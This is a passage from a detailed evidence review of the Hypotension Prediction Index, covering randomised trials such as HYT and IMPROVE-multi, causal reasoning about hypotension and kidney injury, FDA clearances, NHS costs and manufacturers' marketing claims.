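The largest randomised trial of the index is HYT, which Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*. Between October 2022 and February 2024, they randomised 958 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. They analysed 917, excluding 41 with incomplete kidney tests. The patients were at least 65 or in ASA class III or IV, and their average age was 71. All had planned abdominal operations, mostly for cancer,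 and nearly two-thirds had keyhole surgery.

In the index group, the protocol called for treatment when the index rose above 80. Anaesthetists used the measurements on the second screen to choose between fluid, a vasopressor and an inotrope. Their first-choice vasopressor was ephedrine, which narrows blood vessels and stimulates the heart. About a fifth of the patients in this group had a finger cuff instead of an arterial line.

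Anaesthetists in the control group followed local practice, which ranged from basic blood pressure monitoring to treatment guided by the heart's output. They could use any monitor that did not show the index, and 46 percent of their patients had cardiac output monitoring. The trial therefore compared the index and its protocol together with these hospitals' usual care, and it cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the protocol.

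The main outcome was moderate or severe acute kidney injury within seven days. Patients met the definition if their blood creatinine more than doubled or if they produced very little urine for at least 12 hours. The staff who assessed complications did not know which group a patient was in.

| Outcome | With the index (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) | Risk ratio (95 percent confidence interval) |
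|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury | 6.1% | 7.0% | 0.89 (0.54 to 1.49) |
| Any kidney injury | 22.2% | 25.6% | 0.87 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| Dialysis or similar treatment | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.00 (0.30 to 3.67) |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% | 1.08 (0.85 to 1.37) |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.35 (0.36 to 5.10) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the median hospital stay was six days in both groups. Three patients in the index group had heart muscle injury and three had a cardiac arrest, compared with none in the control group, but with so few events these differences could easily be due to chance.

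Edwards did not fund the trial, supply equipment or take part in the analysis. Six of the investigators had received personal fees from the company, and the trial accepted only hospitals that already used the index and could show experience with it. Both facts would more likely favour the index than hide a benefit. However, anaesthetists who have used the index for years may have become more alert to low blood pressure in patients monitored without it.

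Among patients without chronic high blood pressure, moderate or severe kidney injury was a third as common with the index as without it (risk ratio 0.33, 95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.89). However, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues tested many subgroups, and the difference between these patients and the others was no longer significant once they corrected for this, so they draw no conclusion from it.

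Another secondary analysis appears to contain an error. To compare the index with simpler care, the investigators excluded the 210 control patients who had cardiac output monitoring, then reported moderate or severe kidney injury in 26 of 458 control patients, or 5.6 percent. But 458 is the size of the whole control group, so the exclusion should have left 248. If all 26 cases occurred among those 248, the rate was 10.5 percent, well above the 6.1 percent in the index group. If 5.6 percent is correct, there were only about 14 cases and the two groups had similar rates. Even the higher control rate would be weak evidence for the index, because doctors chose which control patients had the extra monitoring and did not assign it at random.

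### How large a benefit HYT could have missed

The confidence interval for the main outcome, moderate or severe kidney injury, runs from 0.54 to 1.49. Multiplying the control group's rate of 7.0 percent by these limits gives a range of 3.8 to 10.4 percent for patients managed with the index. The results are therefore compatible with anything from about 32 fewer cases per 1,000 patients to 34 more, including no effect.

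The investigators had planned for a larger effect in patients at higher risk. Their protocol, *Hypotension prediction index guided goal-directed therapy to reduce postoperative acute kidney injury* (Ripollés-Melchor, Carrasco-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024), assumed that the index would cut kidney injury from 10 to 5 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a trial needs roughly:

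patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With assumed rates of 10 and 5 percent, the calculation gives 432 patients per group. Adding 10 percent for dropouts brings the total close to the 958 that the investigators enrolled. But the actual rate under usual care was 7.0 percent, and with fewer cases to prevent, HYT had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting even a halving of that rate.

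Expecting the index to halve the rate of kidney injury was also optimistic. Kidney injury after surgery has many causes, including infection, bleeding and drugs that damage the kidneys, and a blood pressure alarm affects few of them. If the index prevented one case in five, the rate would fall from 7.0 to 5.6 percent, or 14 fewer cases per 1,000 patients. Many clinicians would want that benefit, but a trial would need about 4,700 patients per group to detect it, ten times as many as HYT had.

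The HYT results make it unlikely that using the index halves the risk of moderate or severe kidney injury in patients like those in the trial, but they do not rule out a smaller benefit or a smaller harm.

### The missing blood pressure data

The index can protect patients only if using it reduces hypotension and if reducing hypotension reduces harm. HYT cannot show which of these conditions was not met, because the investigators did not collect blood pressure readings from the operations. They also did not record how closely anaesthetists followed the treatment protocol.

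Two different situations could have produced the results of HYT. In the first, the control patients had as little hypotension as those in the Athens spine trial, with a median time-weighted average of 0.15 mmHg, and the index lowered it to 0.10 mmHg. There would then have been almost no hypotension to prevent, and the index might still help in hospitals where hypotension is more common. In the second, the index lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.10 mmHg, as in the HYPE trial, but kidney injury stayed the same. If so, even a perfect alarm would probably not protect the kidneys.

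Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues defend the omission by citing earlier trials as evidence that the index reduces hypotension. Results in those trials ranged from a large reduction to none, depending mainly on how well anaesthetists controlled pressure without the index, so they cannot replace measurements at these 28 hospitals. The investigators also say that comparable readings were hard to collect from control patients, who had many different monitors.

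The drug records offer a partial substitute. Anaesthetists gave drugs to support the circulation to 89 percent of patients in the index group and 77 percent in the control group. Among patients who received ephedrine, the median dose was 30 mg with the index and 18 mg without it. Anaesthetists were evidently acting on the index at least some of the time. But more treatment does not prove there was less hypotension, because some patients may have received drugs when their pressure would not have fallen anyway.

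In *Beyond the numbers* (2026), a commentary on the trial, da Hora Passos, Melo and colleagues write that it would have helped to have data on the depth and duration of hypotension, the delay between an alert and treatment, and how often staff followed the algorithm. They suspect that experienced centres already controlled blood pressure well.

The protocol also covered only the operation. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues note that in a substudy of HYPE, the index reduced hypotension during surgery but not afterwards. If hypotension on the ward causes much of the harm, an alarm in the operating room will prevent little of that harm.

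### Lung surgery and the pooled results

A smaller pilot trial by Habicher and colleagues did measure both hypotension and kidney injury. They randomised 150 patients having lung surgery at a single hospital (Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026, *Year in Review 2025*). In the index group, a value of 70 or more triggered a treatment protocol much like the one in the Giessen trial, except that anaesthetists gave a vasopressor only at a MAP of 65 mmHg or lower.

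Patients in the index group had fewer episodes of hypotension and spent less time in it, but kidney injury affected 5 of 75 patients with the index (6.7 percent) and 3 of 71 without it (4.2 percent). Yao and colleagues call the index a "negative control" for hemodynamic treatment alone and infer that protecting the kidneys requires additional measures. Eight cases are too few to support that conclusion. A rough calculation gives a risk ratio of 1.6 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so the trial could not have reliably detected even a halving of the risk of kidney injury.

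The urine tests are more informative because they provide a measurement for every patient, including those who don't develop kidney injury. Habicher and colleagues measured two proteins that rise when kidney cells are under stress and found no difference between the groups. This suggests that reducing hypotension did not reduce kidney stress much, although a pilot this small could miss a modest effect on the proteins.

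In October 2025, several of the HYT investigators published a meta-analysis, *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight trials with 1,534 patients and is meant to be about abdominal surgery, though some trials enrolled patients having other operations. The results below come from only four of the trials, with 1,310 patients.

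| Outcome | Odds ratio with the index | 95 percent confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury | 0.85 | 0.64 to 1.13 | 0.31 to 2.52 |
| Complications | 1.10 | 0.83 to 1.46 | 0.01 to 94.68 |
| Death | 0.96 | 0.32 to 2.83 | 0.00 to 1,408 |

The prediction interval estimates where the true effect would lie in a new, similar trial. With only four trials, the data contain almost no information about how much the effect varies between hospitals, and the intervals for complications and death are too wide to be informative.

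HYT supplied 70 percent of the patients, so its result largely determines the pooled one. When the researchers left HYT out, the odds ratio for kidney injury rose from 0.85 to 1.22, with an interval from 0.66 to 2.24. When they kept only the two trials that defined kidney injury by the standard international criteria, it was 0.77, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.05. Chance could easily produce changes of this size. The meta-analysis also confirms that the index reduces hypotension on average, but the researchers rate the hypotension measurements as at high risk of bias because the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index.

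### Other outcome trials

Edwards began its own trial, which might have added substantially to this evidence. According to trials.co's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, the company planned to compare the index with usual care at 11 American hospitals. The main outcome was a combination of complications related to poor blood supply within 30 days of non-cardiac surgery. The trial started in November 2021 and stopped in December 2022 after enrolling 406 patients. The stated reason was that staff had not followed the protocol when collecting data. Edwards posted results on the public registry in March 2024, according to the trial-tracking site Syfrah, but the October 2025 meta-analysis does not include the trial.

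A conference abstract, *HPI Smart Alerts and Smart Trends* (2025), reports kidney injury in 4.4 percent of patients treated with newer alerts based on the index, compared with a historical rate of 15 percent. The study had no control group, and past rates can be unreliable for comparison. In HYT, for example, investigators expected kidney injury in 10 percent of patients under usual care and found it in 7 percent.

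In April 2026, researchers in Poznań started the HYPE-AORTA trial, which grew out of the same hospital's observational work on aortic surgery. Its registry entry, *The Hypotension Prediction Index Versus Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, lists a target of 200 patients and describes the trial as recruiting. According to *Hypotension Prediction Index versus standard advanced blood pressure monitoring during major abdominal aortic surgery*, the patients will have planned repairs of the abdominal aorta, by open surgery or through a blood vessel. The trial's stated purpose is to test whether the index prevents low blood pressure.

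Kidney injury is common in these patients, affecting 34 of 99 in the hospital's earlier study. A trial of 200 patients would therefore have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. As in HYT, it would probably miss a smaller benefit.

### Association and cause

The case for preventing hypotension rests mainly on observational studies, which consistently find more complications in patients whose blood pressure fell further or stayed low for longer. *Intraoperative hypotension trajectories and their predictive value for major postoperative complications*, a retrospective study, sorted patients into three groups by hypotension pattern. Kidney injury affected 5.9 percent of patients with the mildest pattern and 18.0 percent of those with the most severe. Deaths within 30 days, delirium and admissions to intensive care also increased with the severity of the pattern.

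*Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients* (Runge, Grundmann and Mucha, 2025) found a similar link among patients in the EU HYPROTECT registry, all of whom were monitored with the index. The odds of kidney injury within three days rose by 3 percent for every 10 mmHg-minutes of hypotension (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 5 percent). Patients who were older or sicker, had existing kidney disease or had longer operations were also at higher risk. The link with hypotension remained after the researchers adjusted for these factors.

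If this association is entirely causal, the index should prevent a worthwhile number of kidney injuries. The average reduction in hypotension was 97 mmHg-minutes in the trials pooled by Felippe and colleagues. At 3 percent per 10 mmHg-minutes, that reduction would divide the odds of kidney injury by 1.03^9.7, or 1.33. In HYT's control group, kidney injury of any grade would have fallen from 25.6 to about 20.5 percent, a risk ratio of 0.80. HYT's interval for that outcome, 0.67 to 1.14, includes both 0.80 and 1 (no effect), so we cannot tell from the trials of the index whether the association is causal.

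Low blood pressure may instead be a sign of frailty. Da Hora Passos and colleagues point out that patients who become hypotensive often have weaker hearts, more inflammation or more complex operations, each of which can harm the kidneys directly. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 300 are frail and 700 are robust. Kidney injury affects 15 percent of the frail patients and 5 percent of the robust ones, regardless of their blood pressure. If the frail patients became hypotensive more often, hypotension would be associated with kidney injury even though it did no damage.

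| | With hypotension | Without hypotension |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 180 | 120 |
| Robust patients | 140 | 560 |
| Kidney injuries among the frail | 27 | 18 |
| Kidney injuries among the robust | 7 | 28 |
| Share with kidney injury | 10.6% | 6.8% |

Kidney injury is about 50% more common in the patients with hypotension, although preventing hypotension would not prevent kidney injury in any of them. Researchers can remove this bias from frailty by comparing frail patients only with other frail patients, provided hospital records show who is frail. Age and ASA class partly reflect frailty, but they do not reflect how difficult an operation turned out to be.

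The retrospective study of hypotension patterns may show such a bias. Patients with the most severe pattern also had the most repeat operations within a week and the most surgical infections. A few minutes of low blood pressure seem unlikely to cause a repeat operation, but a difficult first operation could easily cause both the low pressure and the repeat operation.

### Trials of blood pressure targets

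Researchers can test the assumption directly by randomly assigning patients to higher or lower blood pressure, without using the index. An early French trial, INPRESS (2017), strongly supported higher targets. Clinicians kept systolic pressure within 10 percent of the patient's usual level in one group. In the other, they treated patients only when it fell below 80 mmHg or more than 40 percent below the usual level. Organ dysfunction affected 38.1 percent of the first group and 51.7 percent of the second.

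The difference may not be due to the targets alone. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues note in their meta-analysis that patients with individual targets received a continuous infusion of norepinephrine, while the others received vasopressors in separate injections. The lower threshold was also very low, probably equivalent to a MAP below 65 mmHg. INPRESS therefore supports treating clearly low pressures more strongly than it supports raising pressures that are already acceptable.

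POISE-3, a far larger international trial, included 7,490 patients who took medicines for high blood pressure. In one group, anaesthetists aimed for a MAP of at least 80 mmHg and patients stopped some of their medicines around the time of surgery. In the other group, anaesthetists aimed for at least 60 mmHg and patients kept taking their medicines. Major vascular complications within 30 days affected 13.9 percent of the first group and 14.0 percent of the second (hazard ratio 0.99, 95 percent confidence interval 0.88 to 1.12). A substudy found no evidence of a difference in thinking and memory.

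In 2025, two more large trials tested higher targets. In one, IMPROVE-multi, researchers at 15 German university hospitals measured each patient's blood pressure for a night before major abdominal surgery, according to the trial-appraisal website Critical Care Reviews. Anaesthetists then aimed to keep MAP at or above either the patient's own night-time average, typically about 84 mmHg, or the usual minimum of 65 mmHg. The main outcome combined kidney injury, heart muscle injury, cardiac arrest and death within seven days.

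IMPROVE-multi reports the measurements of hypotension that HYT lacks. The median area below 65 mmHg was 6 mmHg-minutes with individual targets and 48 mmHg-minutes with the usual target, so the anaesthetists prevented most of the hypotension. Yet the main outcome occurred in 33.5 percent of patients with individual targets and 30.5 percent of those with the usual target (risk ratio 1.10, 95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.30). Kidney injury alone occurred in 12.7 and 10.2 percent, respectively. More patients with individual targets had chronic high blood pressure before surgery (54 against 47 percent), which may have made their results look slightly worse.

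The other trial, PRETREAT, came even closer to testing the idea behind the index, because it compared preventing hypotension with treating it after it appears. *The effect of proactive versus reactive treatment of hypotension on postoperative disability* (Kant, van Klei and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The investigators, who included members of the HYPE team, set a minimum MAP of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg based on each patient's estimated risk of hypotension, instead of using an alarm. Anaesthetists in the comparison group managed blood pressure as they saw fit.

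PRETREAT stopped early, after enrolling 3,247 of a planned 5,000 patients, because it had little chance of showing a benefit. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports an average disability score after six months of 17.7 with preventive treatment and 18.2 without it, where lower scores are better. None of the 23 secondary outcomes differed significantly. The College gives the probability of benefit as 0.1 percent, which must refer to a benefit large enough to matter to patients, because the preventive group's score was slightly better.

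| Trial | Patients | Higher-pressure strategy | Comparison | Main result (higher pressure first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPRESS | 292 | Systolic pressure near the patient's usual level | Treatment at very low systolic pressures | Organ dysfunction, 38.1% and 51.7% |
| POISE-3 | 7,490 | MAP of at least 80 mmHg, some medicines stopped | MAP of at least 60 mmHg, medicines continued | Vascular complications, 13.9% and 14.0% |
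| IMPROVE-multi | 1,134 | At least the patient's night-time MAP | MAP of at least 65 mmHg | Organ injury, cardiac arrest or death, 33.5% and 30.5% |
| PRETREAT | 3,247 | Minimum MAP of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, by risk | Anaesthetist's judgement | Disability score, 17.7 and 18.2 |

The three largest trials found no benefit. The only trial that found one was the smallest, and it allowed the lowest blood pressures in its comparison group. The meta-analysis by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues also cites pooled trials in which accepting a MAP of around 60 mmHg did not increase deaths. Patients treated this way had less atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and shorter hospital stays.

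Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 678 elderly patients with chronic high blood pressure. According to Szrama and colleagues, kidney injury in the trial was most common when MAP was below 80 mmHg or above 96 mmHg. Some patients may have a best MAP range. If so, an alarm set at 65 mmHg would be too low for them, but a higher target for everyone would be too crude.

None of these trials tested whether severe hypotension is safe. No investigator left patients at a MAP of 45 mmHg, and anaesthetists in every comparison group could treat a dangerous fall in pressure. The trials show little or no benefit from raising pressure further in patients whose anaesthetists already prevent the worst falls. Anaesthetists probably already do so at most hospitals that can afford the index.

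A larger international trial, GUARDIAN, may narrow the remaining uncertainty. Li (2023) describes plans to enrol 6,254 patients and test whether tight control of blood pressure during and after surgery reduces a combination of organ injuries, infections and deaths within 30 days. The planners began with a pilot of 80 patients to check that anaesthetists could achieve a clear difference in pressure between the groups.

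### Why less hypotension may not protect patients

Frailty could explain why the observational studies and the trials had different results, but other explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

The differences in pressure may have been too small to affect outcomes. In IMPROVE-multi, the medians differed by 42 mmHg-minutes, equivalent to about eight minutes at 60 mmHg. If hypotension were as harmful as the registry's association suggests, removing that much would lower kidney injury from 10.2 to about 9.1 percent, a risk ratio of 0.89. The trial's interval for kidney injury runs from 0.90 to 1.72, so it only just excludes an effect of this size. If most harm comes from brief periods of very low pressure, as the POQI panel believes, preventing many shallow dips would do little good.

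Blood flow may matter more than arterial pressure. Flow through the kidney depends on the difference between the pressure of the blood entering and leaving it, and on the resistance of the kidney's vessels:

kidney blood flow = (MAP − pressure in the kidney's veins) ÷ resistance

Da Hora Passos and colleagues explain that abdominal surgery can raise the pressure in the veins, especially when surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas for keyhole surgery. At a MAP of 75 mmHg, a rise in venous pressure from 5 to 15 mmHg reduces the driving pressure from 70 to 60 mmHg. Neither the index nor the ordinary monitor measures venous pressure.

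They also cite experiments by Brezis and colleagues in which a controlled fall in pressure increased the oxygen level deep inside the kidney. With less blood to filter, the kidney did less work and used less oxygen. These experiments cannot show how a surgical patient's kidneys respond, but they undermine the assumption that every fall in pressure deprives the kidney of oxygen.

In letters summarised by Critical Care Reviews, critics of IMPROVE-multi made the related argument that a normal MAP achieved with vasopressors does not guarantee enough blood flow, and that treatment should depend on why the pressure fell. They also questioned the choice of target, since pressure is lower at night than during the day and a single night in hospital may not be typical. These objections apply less to the index trials, whose protocols usually matched treatment to the cause. But HYT used such a protocol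 and found no clear benefit. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues also note in their meta-analysis that treatment guided by cardiac output did not improve outcomes in two recent trials, OPTIMISE II and iPEGASUS.

The treatment may also cause harm that offsets its benefit. For example, if a vasopressor raises MAP from 65 to 75 mmHg while venous pressure stays at 5 mmHg, the driving pressure in the formula above rises by 17 percent, from 60 to 70 mmHg. But if the drug also narrows the kidney's own vessels enough to raise their resistance by 20 percent, blood flow through the kidney falls by about 3 percent despite the higher MAP.

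In IMPROVE-multi, the median dose of norepinephrine was 1.53 mg with individual targets and 1.25 mg with the usual target. Ten patients with individual targets had a heart attack within 90 days, compared with three patients with the usual target, but the confidence interval for the risk ratio (0.92 to 12.07) includes no effect. Sixteen patients died in each group. Observational studies link higher vasopressor doses to more kidney injury, but they have the same weakness as the studies on hypotension, because the sickest patients need the highest doses.

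In HYT, the two groups also received different drugs. Almost a quarter of control patients were given phenylephrine, which was not part of the index protocol. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues suggest that norepinephrine may preserve blood flow to the kidneys better than phenylephrine, which would have favoured the index group. They also suggest that phenylephrine may have kept blood pressure high enough to protect the control patients too.

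Other measures can prevent at least some kidney injury after surgery. Yao and colleagues describe BigpAK-2, a trial of 1,180 patients whose urine showed signs of kidney stress. Half received preventive care that included closely monitoring the circulation, managing fluids carefully and avoiding drugs that can harm the kidneys. Within three days, 14.4 percent of these patients had moderate or severe kidney injury, compared with 22.3 percent of those who received usual care. After 90 days, however, about 11 percent of each group had serious kidney problems.

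## Regulatory clearance, price, marketing claims and uptake in hospitals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Edwards to sell the index in the United States in March 2018, before results from the first randomised trials were reported, largely because the index appeared to predict hypotension in recordings from past patients. Edwards did not have to show that it prevents kidney injury or death. The FDA later cleared the index for more patients, monitors and blood pressure targets, again without evidence of better outcomes.

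### The 2018 authorisation

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the middle class, class II, reach the market because they closely resemble a device already on sale. A device with no such predecessor falls into class III, which has the strictest requirements, unless the manufacturer asks the FDA for a De Novo classification into a lower class. The manufacturer must then show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks, and that rules called general and special controls can keep the device reasonably safe and effective. The manufacturer does not have to run a randomised trial or prove that the device works better than existing equipment.

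Edwards filed its De Novo request on 26 September 2016, about ten months before Hatib and colleagues submitted their development paper. The FDA granted the request on 16 March 2018 and created a new class II category, the "adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator" (21 CFR 870.2210). "Adjunctive" means clinicians should use the device alongside other information about the patient.

The evidence consisted of recordings from 256 surgical patients, the experiments on five pigs and a test of whether clinicians understood the display. The FDA summary on Innolitics gives these results at the alarm threshold of 85:

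| | Edwards's own database | University hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 52 | 204 |
| Hypotensive events | 1,058 | 1,923 |
| Non-events | 521 | 3,731 |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 65.8% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.88 |

According to these figures, fewer than one alarm in 50 was false, but in the surgical patients Mulder and colleagues studied, about two in three were. Part of the gap arises because events made up 67 percent of the samples in the first database and 34 percent in the second, far more than in continuous monitoring.

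The mix of events and non-events cannot explain the whole gap. Even if hypotension followed only 5 percent of index readings, a sensitivity of 65.8 percent and a specificity of 99.4 percent would give a positive predictive value of 85 percent. So the specificity must also be higher than clinicians can expect in ordinary use. The public summary does not explain how Edwards chose the non-events, but excluding those with a low MAP could produce a specificity this high, as Ligtenberg's thesis showed.

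The special controls require a manufacturer to describe its algorithm to the FDA, validate it on independent data and report its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. The data must represent the intended patients, and the manufacturer must justify any selection of data. The labelling must give the expected time between a warning and the event. None of the controls requires a comparison with the vital signs already on the monitor, so a company can meet them without testing whether its device predicts the event better than the current MAP does.

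The FDA identified false alarms as the main risk. An anaesthetist who relied on a single high reading might give a patient fluid or a vasopressor unnecessarily. The safeguards against this are the labelling and a usability test, in which 15 doctors and nurses used the monitor in a simulation and were asked questions to check that they understood the need to consider other measurements after a high reading. At least 80 percent gave the desired answer to each question, so up to three of the 15 may have answered any given question differently. A simulation also provides little evidence of how anaesthetists respond to repeated alarms during a long operation.

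In its summary, the FDA rated the software as a "moderate" concern because a fault would probably cause only minor injury as long as clinicians could still see the other vital signs.

### Later clearances

Once a De Novo device is on the market, its manufacturer can bring out new versions through a simpler procedure, the 510(k). The manufacturer must show that the new version is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the data show that the new version is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer does not have to show that patients benefit, and the FDA does not re-examine the evidence for the predicate.

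In its clearance letter for the adjustable version, the FDA (2023) reminded Edwards that clearance did not certify that the device met other federal requirements, and that labelling "must be truthful and not misleading".

| Date | Change | Evidence in the public summary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Use in non-surgical patients | Clinical performance data, without figures |
| July 2021 | New study results in the labelling | 460 patients, compared with historical controls |
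| June 2023 | MAP targets from 55 to 85 mmHg, and finger cuffs for non-surgical patients | Clinical data, without accuracy figures |
| December 2025 | Newer finger cuff and changes to the monitor | No new clinical testing |

Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index* covers the 2019 clearance, in which Edwards also renamed dP/dt on the second screen. Edwards had described it as a measure of the heart's contractility and now called it the "systolic slope". The new name describes what the sensor measures at the wrist, so the clinician has to judge what that implies about the heart.

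The July 2021 clearance changed only the labelling. In its submission, Edwards described the index as "identical to itself" and added results from the American study that Bao and colleagues later published. According to Innolitics, patients with the index had a mean of 11.97 minutes of hypotension, compared with 28.20 minutes in the 2017 patients, a reduction of 57.6 percent. The target was a reduction of at least 25 percent. The study recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device.

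Bao and colleagues reported means of 9 and 25 minutes for the same comparison, a reduction of about 65 percent. The FDA figures probably leave out patients who had no hypotension. In the 2017 group, 88 percent of patients had some, and 88 percent of the FDA's 28.20 minutes is 24.8, which rounds to the published 25. Neither reduction is a good estimate of the index's effect, because both depend on the historical controls.

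In May 2025 the FDA cleared a related product, the Hypertension Prediction Index, which warns of high blood pressure. It predicts a MAP above 115 mmHg for at least a minute, or a rise of more than 20 percent when MAP is already above 95 mmHg. Edwards used a monitor with the hypotension index as the predicate device. The new software predicts the opposite event using a model Edwards calls "slightly different", but it has a similar purpose and takes the same inputs.

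In 1,813 patients with arterial lines, the new index had a sensitivity of 99.7 percent, a specificity of 93.7 percent and a positive predictive value of 73.5 percent, according to Innolitics. The summary again gives no results for current MAP as a predictor.

None of the clearances describes a retrained hypotension index. Edwards told the FDA in 2021 that the algorithm was identical to the 2018 version, and in 2023 that the core algorithm had not changed. Innolitics' *QAQ · Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* lists five authorisations in the index's device class up to June 2026, and the only new algorithm among them since 2018 is for high blood pressure.

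The class list leaves out clearances for whole monitors. In the most recent of these, in December 2025, the FDA cleared an updated monitor with four software modifications, none of them to the index's algorithm. Manufacturers can make some minor changes without a new clearance, but retraining the model would probably require one. The index on sale therefore appears to be the one that Edwards trained before 2018, with the selection rule that Enevoldsen and Vistisen criticised in 2022.

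### Information "for reference only"

The FDA cleared the index as additional information "for reference only" and states that "no therapeutic decisions should be made based solely" on it. When the alarm sounds, the labelling directs clinicians to check the second screen and the patient's other measurements for a possible cause before deciding what to do.

The trial protocols gave the index a larger role. In HYT, anaesthetists were to treat patients when the index rose above 80, which is below the monitor's alarm threshold. The lung surgery trial used a value of 70, and the caesarean trial in Kuala Lumpur had a protocol for values as low as 50. In the Athens spine trial, the anaesthetist had to respond to an alarm within two minutes.

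Most of these protocols fit the wording of the clearance, because anaesthetists used other measurements to choose between fluid, a vasopressor and an inotrope. But if a protocol requires treatment whenever the index crosses a threshold, the index alone determines whether the patient is treated, and a false alarm leads to the unnecessary treatment that the FDA considered the main risk. Some protocols reduced this risk by requiring a low MAP before a vasopressor was given or by letting anaesthetists watch the patient more closely instead of treating.

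The protocols went further than the US labelling, but this broke no rules. The labelling does not bind researchers in Spain or Malaysia, and American doctors may depart from it when they judge that a patient will benefit.

Supporters of the index argue that the American trial by Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues found no benefit because staff ignored alerts. If they are right, a hospital that wants the benefits seen in other trials must persuade its staff to act on most alarms. Staff can do so and still follow the labelling if they check the patient first, but each check uses up some of the few minutes' warning that the index provides.

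### What the index costs

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published a briefing on the index in July 2021. Briefings of this kind describe a new product for hospitals that may want to buy it, but they do not recommend for or against it. NICE gave these prices, excluding value-added tax:

| | With the index | Standard arterial-line monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, one per patient | £400 | £13 to £24 |
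| Monitor | £27,470 | £10,000 to £23,000 |

Edwards offered discounts for larger orders and included staff training in the price. The monitor lasts five to seven years. If a hospital used one for 200 patients a year over six years, the monitor would cost about £23 per patient. Most of the expense comes from the single-use sensors, which each cost roughly £380 more than an ordinary sensor.

Edwards told NICE that the index could pay for itself by preventing kidney and heart injuries and shortening hospital stays. NICE found no published evidence of savings. The company's monitor can also display other measurements, which might reduce the number of monitors in an operating room, but experts told NICE that hospitals would still need other monitors too.

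In HYT, patients monitored with the index had about nine fewer cases of moderate or severe kidney injury per 1,000. At the 2021 list price, sensors for 1,000 patients would cost about £380,000 more than ordinary ones, or roughly £42,000 for each case prevented. The real figure could be much lower or higher, and the index may prevent no cases, because the difference in HYT was well within the range of chance. A hospital that set its existing MAP alarm at 72 mmHg would not need the more expensive sensors.

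A more recent American figure comes from the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which put the average cost at $300 per use in May 2024.

### Uptake and professional guidance

In 2021, one hospital in Britain's National Health Service used the index routinely and two NHS trusts used it in clinical trials, according to NICE. It was already more common elsewhere in Europe. The 12 hospitals recruited to the EU HYPROTECT registry, in five countries, used the index in everyday care. HYT, which was open only to hospitals with experience of the index, included 27 in Spain. These two counts are minimums, and they can't be used to estimate the share of all hospitals that use the index, because researchers chose hospitals that had it.

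A hospital that has the index may still use it for only a minority of patients. In the study by Runge and colleagues in Herne, only 204 of 769 patients had it, partly because the department had a limited number of devices. The index also cannot work for most surgical patients, because their blood pressure is measured only with an arm cuff.

The innovation committee of the American Society of Anesthesiologists describes the index in a short note, not a practice guideline. The committee credits the index with "superior predictive ability" over commonly measured variables and cites the 2020 comparison by Davies and colleagues. An erratum has withdrawn that paper's main conclusion. But the committee also states that further work is needed to show whether avoiding hypotension with the index reduces complications.

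Anaesthetists can follow the German guideline and the POQI panel's advice without the index, because an ordinary arterial line measures MAP and other blood-flow monitors can help identify why it falls.

### What the companies claim

Edwards Lifesciences' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, a 2023 brochure for European customers, describes the index as better at predicting hypotension than MAP and six other measurements. The source for this claim is again the 2020 comparison. The brochure also advertises a 57 percent reduction in the duration of hypotension, apparently the figure from the 2021 labelling, and discloses in a footnote that the study used historical controls.

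The brochure cites two randomised trials in which the index reduced hypotension: HYPE and the German hip-replacement trial by Schneck and colleagues. Together they analysed 109 randomised patients. The brochure does not mention the trial by Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, which had 214 patients and found no reduction. Edwards had funded all three trials, and NICE had summarised them in 2021.

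In a 2020 talk reported by Jercich, Feras Hatib of Edwards said that researchers in a German study had "completely eliminate[d] hypotension". He was probably referring to the hip-replacement trial. According to NICE, fewer patients in that trial had hypotension with the index, and they spent less time in it. The brochure gives a rate of zero events per hour with the index, but if that is a median, it means only that at least half of the patients had none.

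BD bought Edwards's patient-monitoring business, including the index, for $4.2 billion in September 2024. The December 2025 FDA clearance still listed Edwards as the applicant, although the contacts named there worked for BD.

On its product page, BD's *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index™ Software*, the company calls the index "Clinically Proven to reduce the burden of intraoperative hypotension". The main evidence on the page is the EU HYPROTECT registry, which had no control group. BD compares it with a study of American patients who did not have the index:

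| | Registry patients, with the index | American patients, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No hypotension | 41% | 12% |
| Time in hypotension | 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
| ASA class III or IV | About 43% | 100% |

BD gives the first two rows but not the third, which shows how much sicker the American patients were. Those patients appear to be the same 22,109 who served as historical controls in the 2021 labelling.

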